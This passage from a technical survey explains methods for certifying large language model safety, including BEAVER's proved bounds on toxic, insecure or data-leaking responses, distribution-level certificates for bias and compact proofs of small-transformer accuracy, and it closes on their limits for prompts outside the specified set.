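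The results also depend on the oracle. For toxic text, the oracle is another neural network, which can be wrong. For code, it is a set of rules for detecting insecure patterns, and BEAVER stops extending a partial response as soon as it breaks one. This assumes that no continuation could repair the response, which Wadhwa and colleagues do not prove for their rules.

The BEAVER paper reports that its method identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts for toxic text as a sampling method with the same budget. But the sampling method also had to give guaranteed limits. It added up the probabilities of the different responses it drew, so a repeated response added nothing. An ordinary statistical estimate would have done much better at finding risky prompts, so BEAVER's real advantage is that it provides proof. For Gemma-3-12B, at least 68% of responses were toxic on average. The budget of 2,500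 runs allows at least 78 responses, which is more than enough to show with very high confidence that a prompt with that toxicity rate exceeds the 10% limit.

Rare failures are harder for both methods. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses signals from inside the model to explore the continuations most likely to become harmful, rather than the most probable ones. This gives a proved minimum for the probability of harm, which can be above zero even when harm is extremely rare. The paper also computes statistical limits from randomly sampled responses. The proved minimum can show that a prompt is dangerous but never that it is safe. When Wadhwa and colleagues implemented this method themselves, it identified fewer risky prompts than BEAVER.

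### From one prompt to a distribution

A developer usually wants to know about many prompts. The standard approach is to define a distribution, draw prompts from it at random, check each one and calculate a confidence interval. For example, if 300 prompts all pass, Wilks's rule gives 95% confidence that at least 99% of the distribution would pass.

Chaudhary and colleagues use this approach for bias. According to *Lumos* (2025), they take prompts that are identical except for a sensitive attribute, such as gender or race, and add the same randomly chosen prefix to each. A judge program checks whether the responses have the same meaning. Each set of prompts counts as one sample, so the certificate bounds how often the model treats the groups differently across the chosen prefixes. Wadhwa and colleagues list related work on reading comprehension, long conversations and how AI agents choose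 tools, all with statistical guarantees instead of proofs.

BEAVER can be combined with this approach. It gives proved limits for each sampled prompt, so only the choice of prompts is random. For leaks of private email addresses, Wadhwa and colleagues conclude with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the prompts in their distribution are risky for each of the five models. For insecure code, the figure is at least 27% for every model. For toxic text, it ranges from 14% for Qwen3-4B to between 83% and 90% for the three worst models. (The paper's introduction gives 42% as the minimum for all three tasks, which contradicts these results.)

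The prompts are drawn from a finite list. For toxic text, the list pairs each of 50 requests with 100 to 200 sets of instructions, for a total of at most 10,000 prompts. BEAVER checked 300 of them in under 25 minutes, so at that rate it could check the whole list in about 14 hours, which would remove the sampling error.

Models that write out their reasoning before answering add another random step. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 chains of reasoning for each of ten prompts per task and computed bounds on the answers that follow each chain. When the code drafted in the reasoning was secure, the final answer was still provably risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other.

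### Proofs about every input of a small transformer

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds on a model's accuracy over its whole domain, using an explanation of how the model works to shorten the proof.

They trained 151 small one-layer transformers to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can test them all. Exhaustive testing is also a proof, but the number of inputs grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, and four was the longest for which it was feasible.

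The models give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the one just below it, then copy what they attend to. A shorter proof uses this structure to check only sequences with at most three different numbers and derive a result for the others.

| Proof | Calculations | Proved accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Test every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
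| Use more of the explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer calculations than the first, and its result of 95.3% is less than five percentage points lower. That percentage is the equivalent of a coverage fraction.

The shorter proofs lose more because the explanation is incomplete. For example, the models' attention also depends slightly on a number's position. Removing this effect barely changes the accuracy, but a proof has to allow for the worst way many such small effects could combine.

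In a deep network, these errors can multiply. Suppose each of ten layers adds an error of 0.01 and can double the error it receives. The total could then reach 10.23, although the layers' own errors add up to only 0.1. *BlockCert* (2025) uses a formula of this kind to bound the difference between TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, and a simplified copy of it. A computer has checked the proof of the formula, but some of the numbers used in it were measured on sample texts, so the paper claims no guarantee for all possible inputs.

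*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to remove another obstacle, the need to write each compact proof by hand. A crosscoder is a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into simpler features across many layers. The paper shows how to turn a crosscoder into a proof, but the resulting limits are informative only within single layers because the errors for a whole model are too large. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), compact proofs still work only on small models, as does a related method that uses neural network verifiers to find the relevant parts of a model.

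*Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron, 2025) offers perhaps the closest equivalent of a verified region for prompts. Its algorithm can prove that after a certain fixed text, a model's output stays the same whatever text follows, up to a set length. The proof does not show that the output is correct, and they tested the algorithm on a one-layer transformer.

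### Prompts outside the specification

None of these methods shows how a large language model will respond to a prompt outside the specified set or distribution. For example, BEAVER's limits for one prompt do not apply to the same prompt with a comma added. The new prompt may well produce similar responses, but its guaranteed limits start again at 0% and 100%.

A certificate for a distribution has the same gap, because someone who invents a new way to provoke harmful responses is using prompts that aren't on the developer's list. Even among the listed prompts, a result of 99% is compatible with some that always fail. Evidence of danger is more robust. If BEAVER proves that a model leaks an email address in response to one prompt, that finding holds whatever the model does on other prompts.

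The controllers in the previous section could fall back on another system whenever an input lay outside the verified regions. Similarly, a product that sends a language model only a few hundred fixed prompts could verify those prompts and reject all others. This wouldn't work for a chatbot that accepts free text, because almost every prompt it receives is new.
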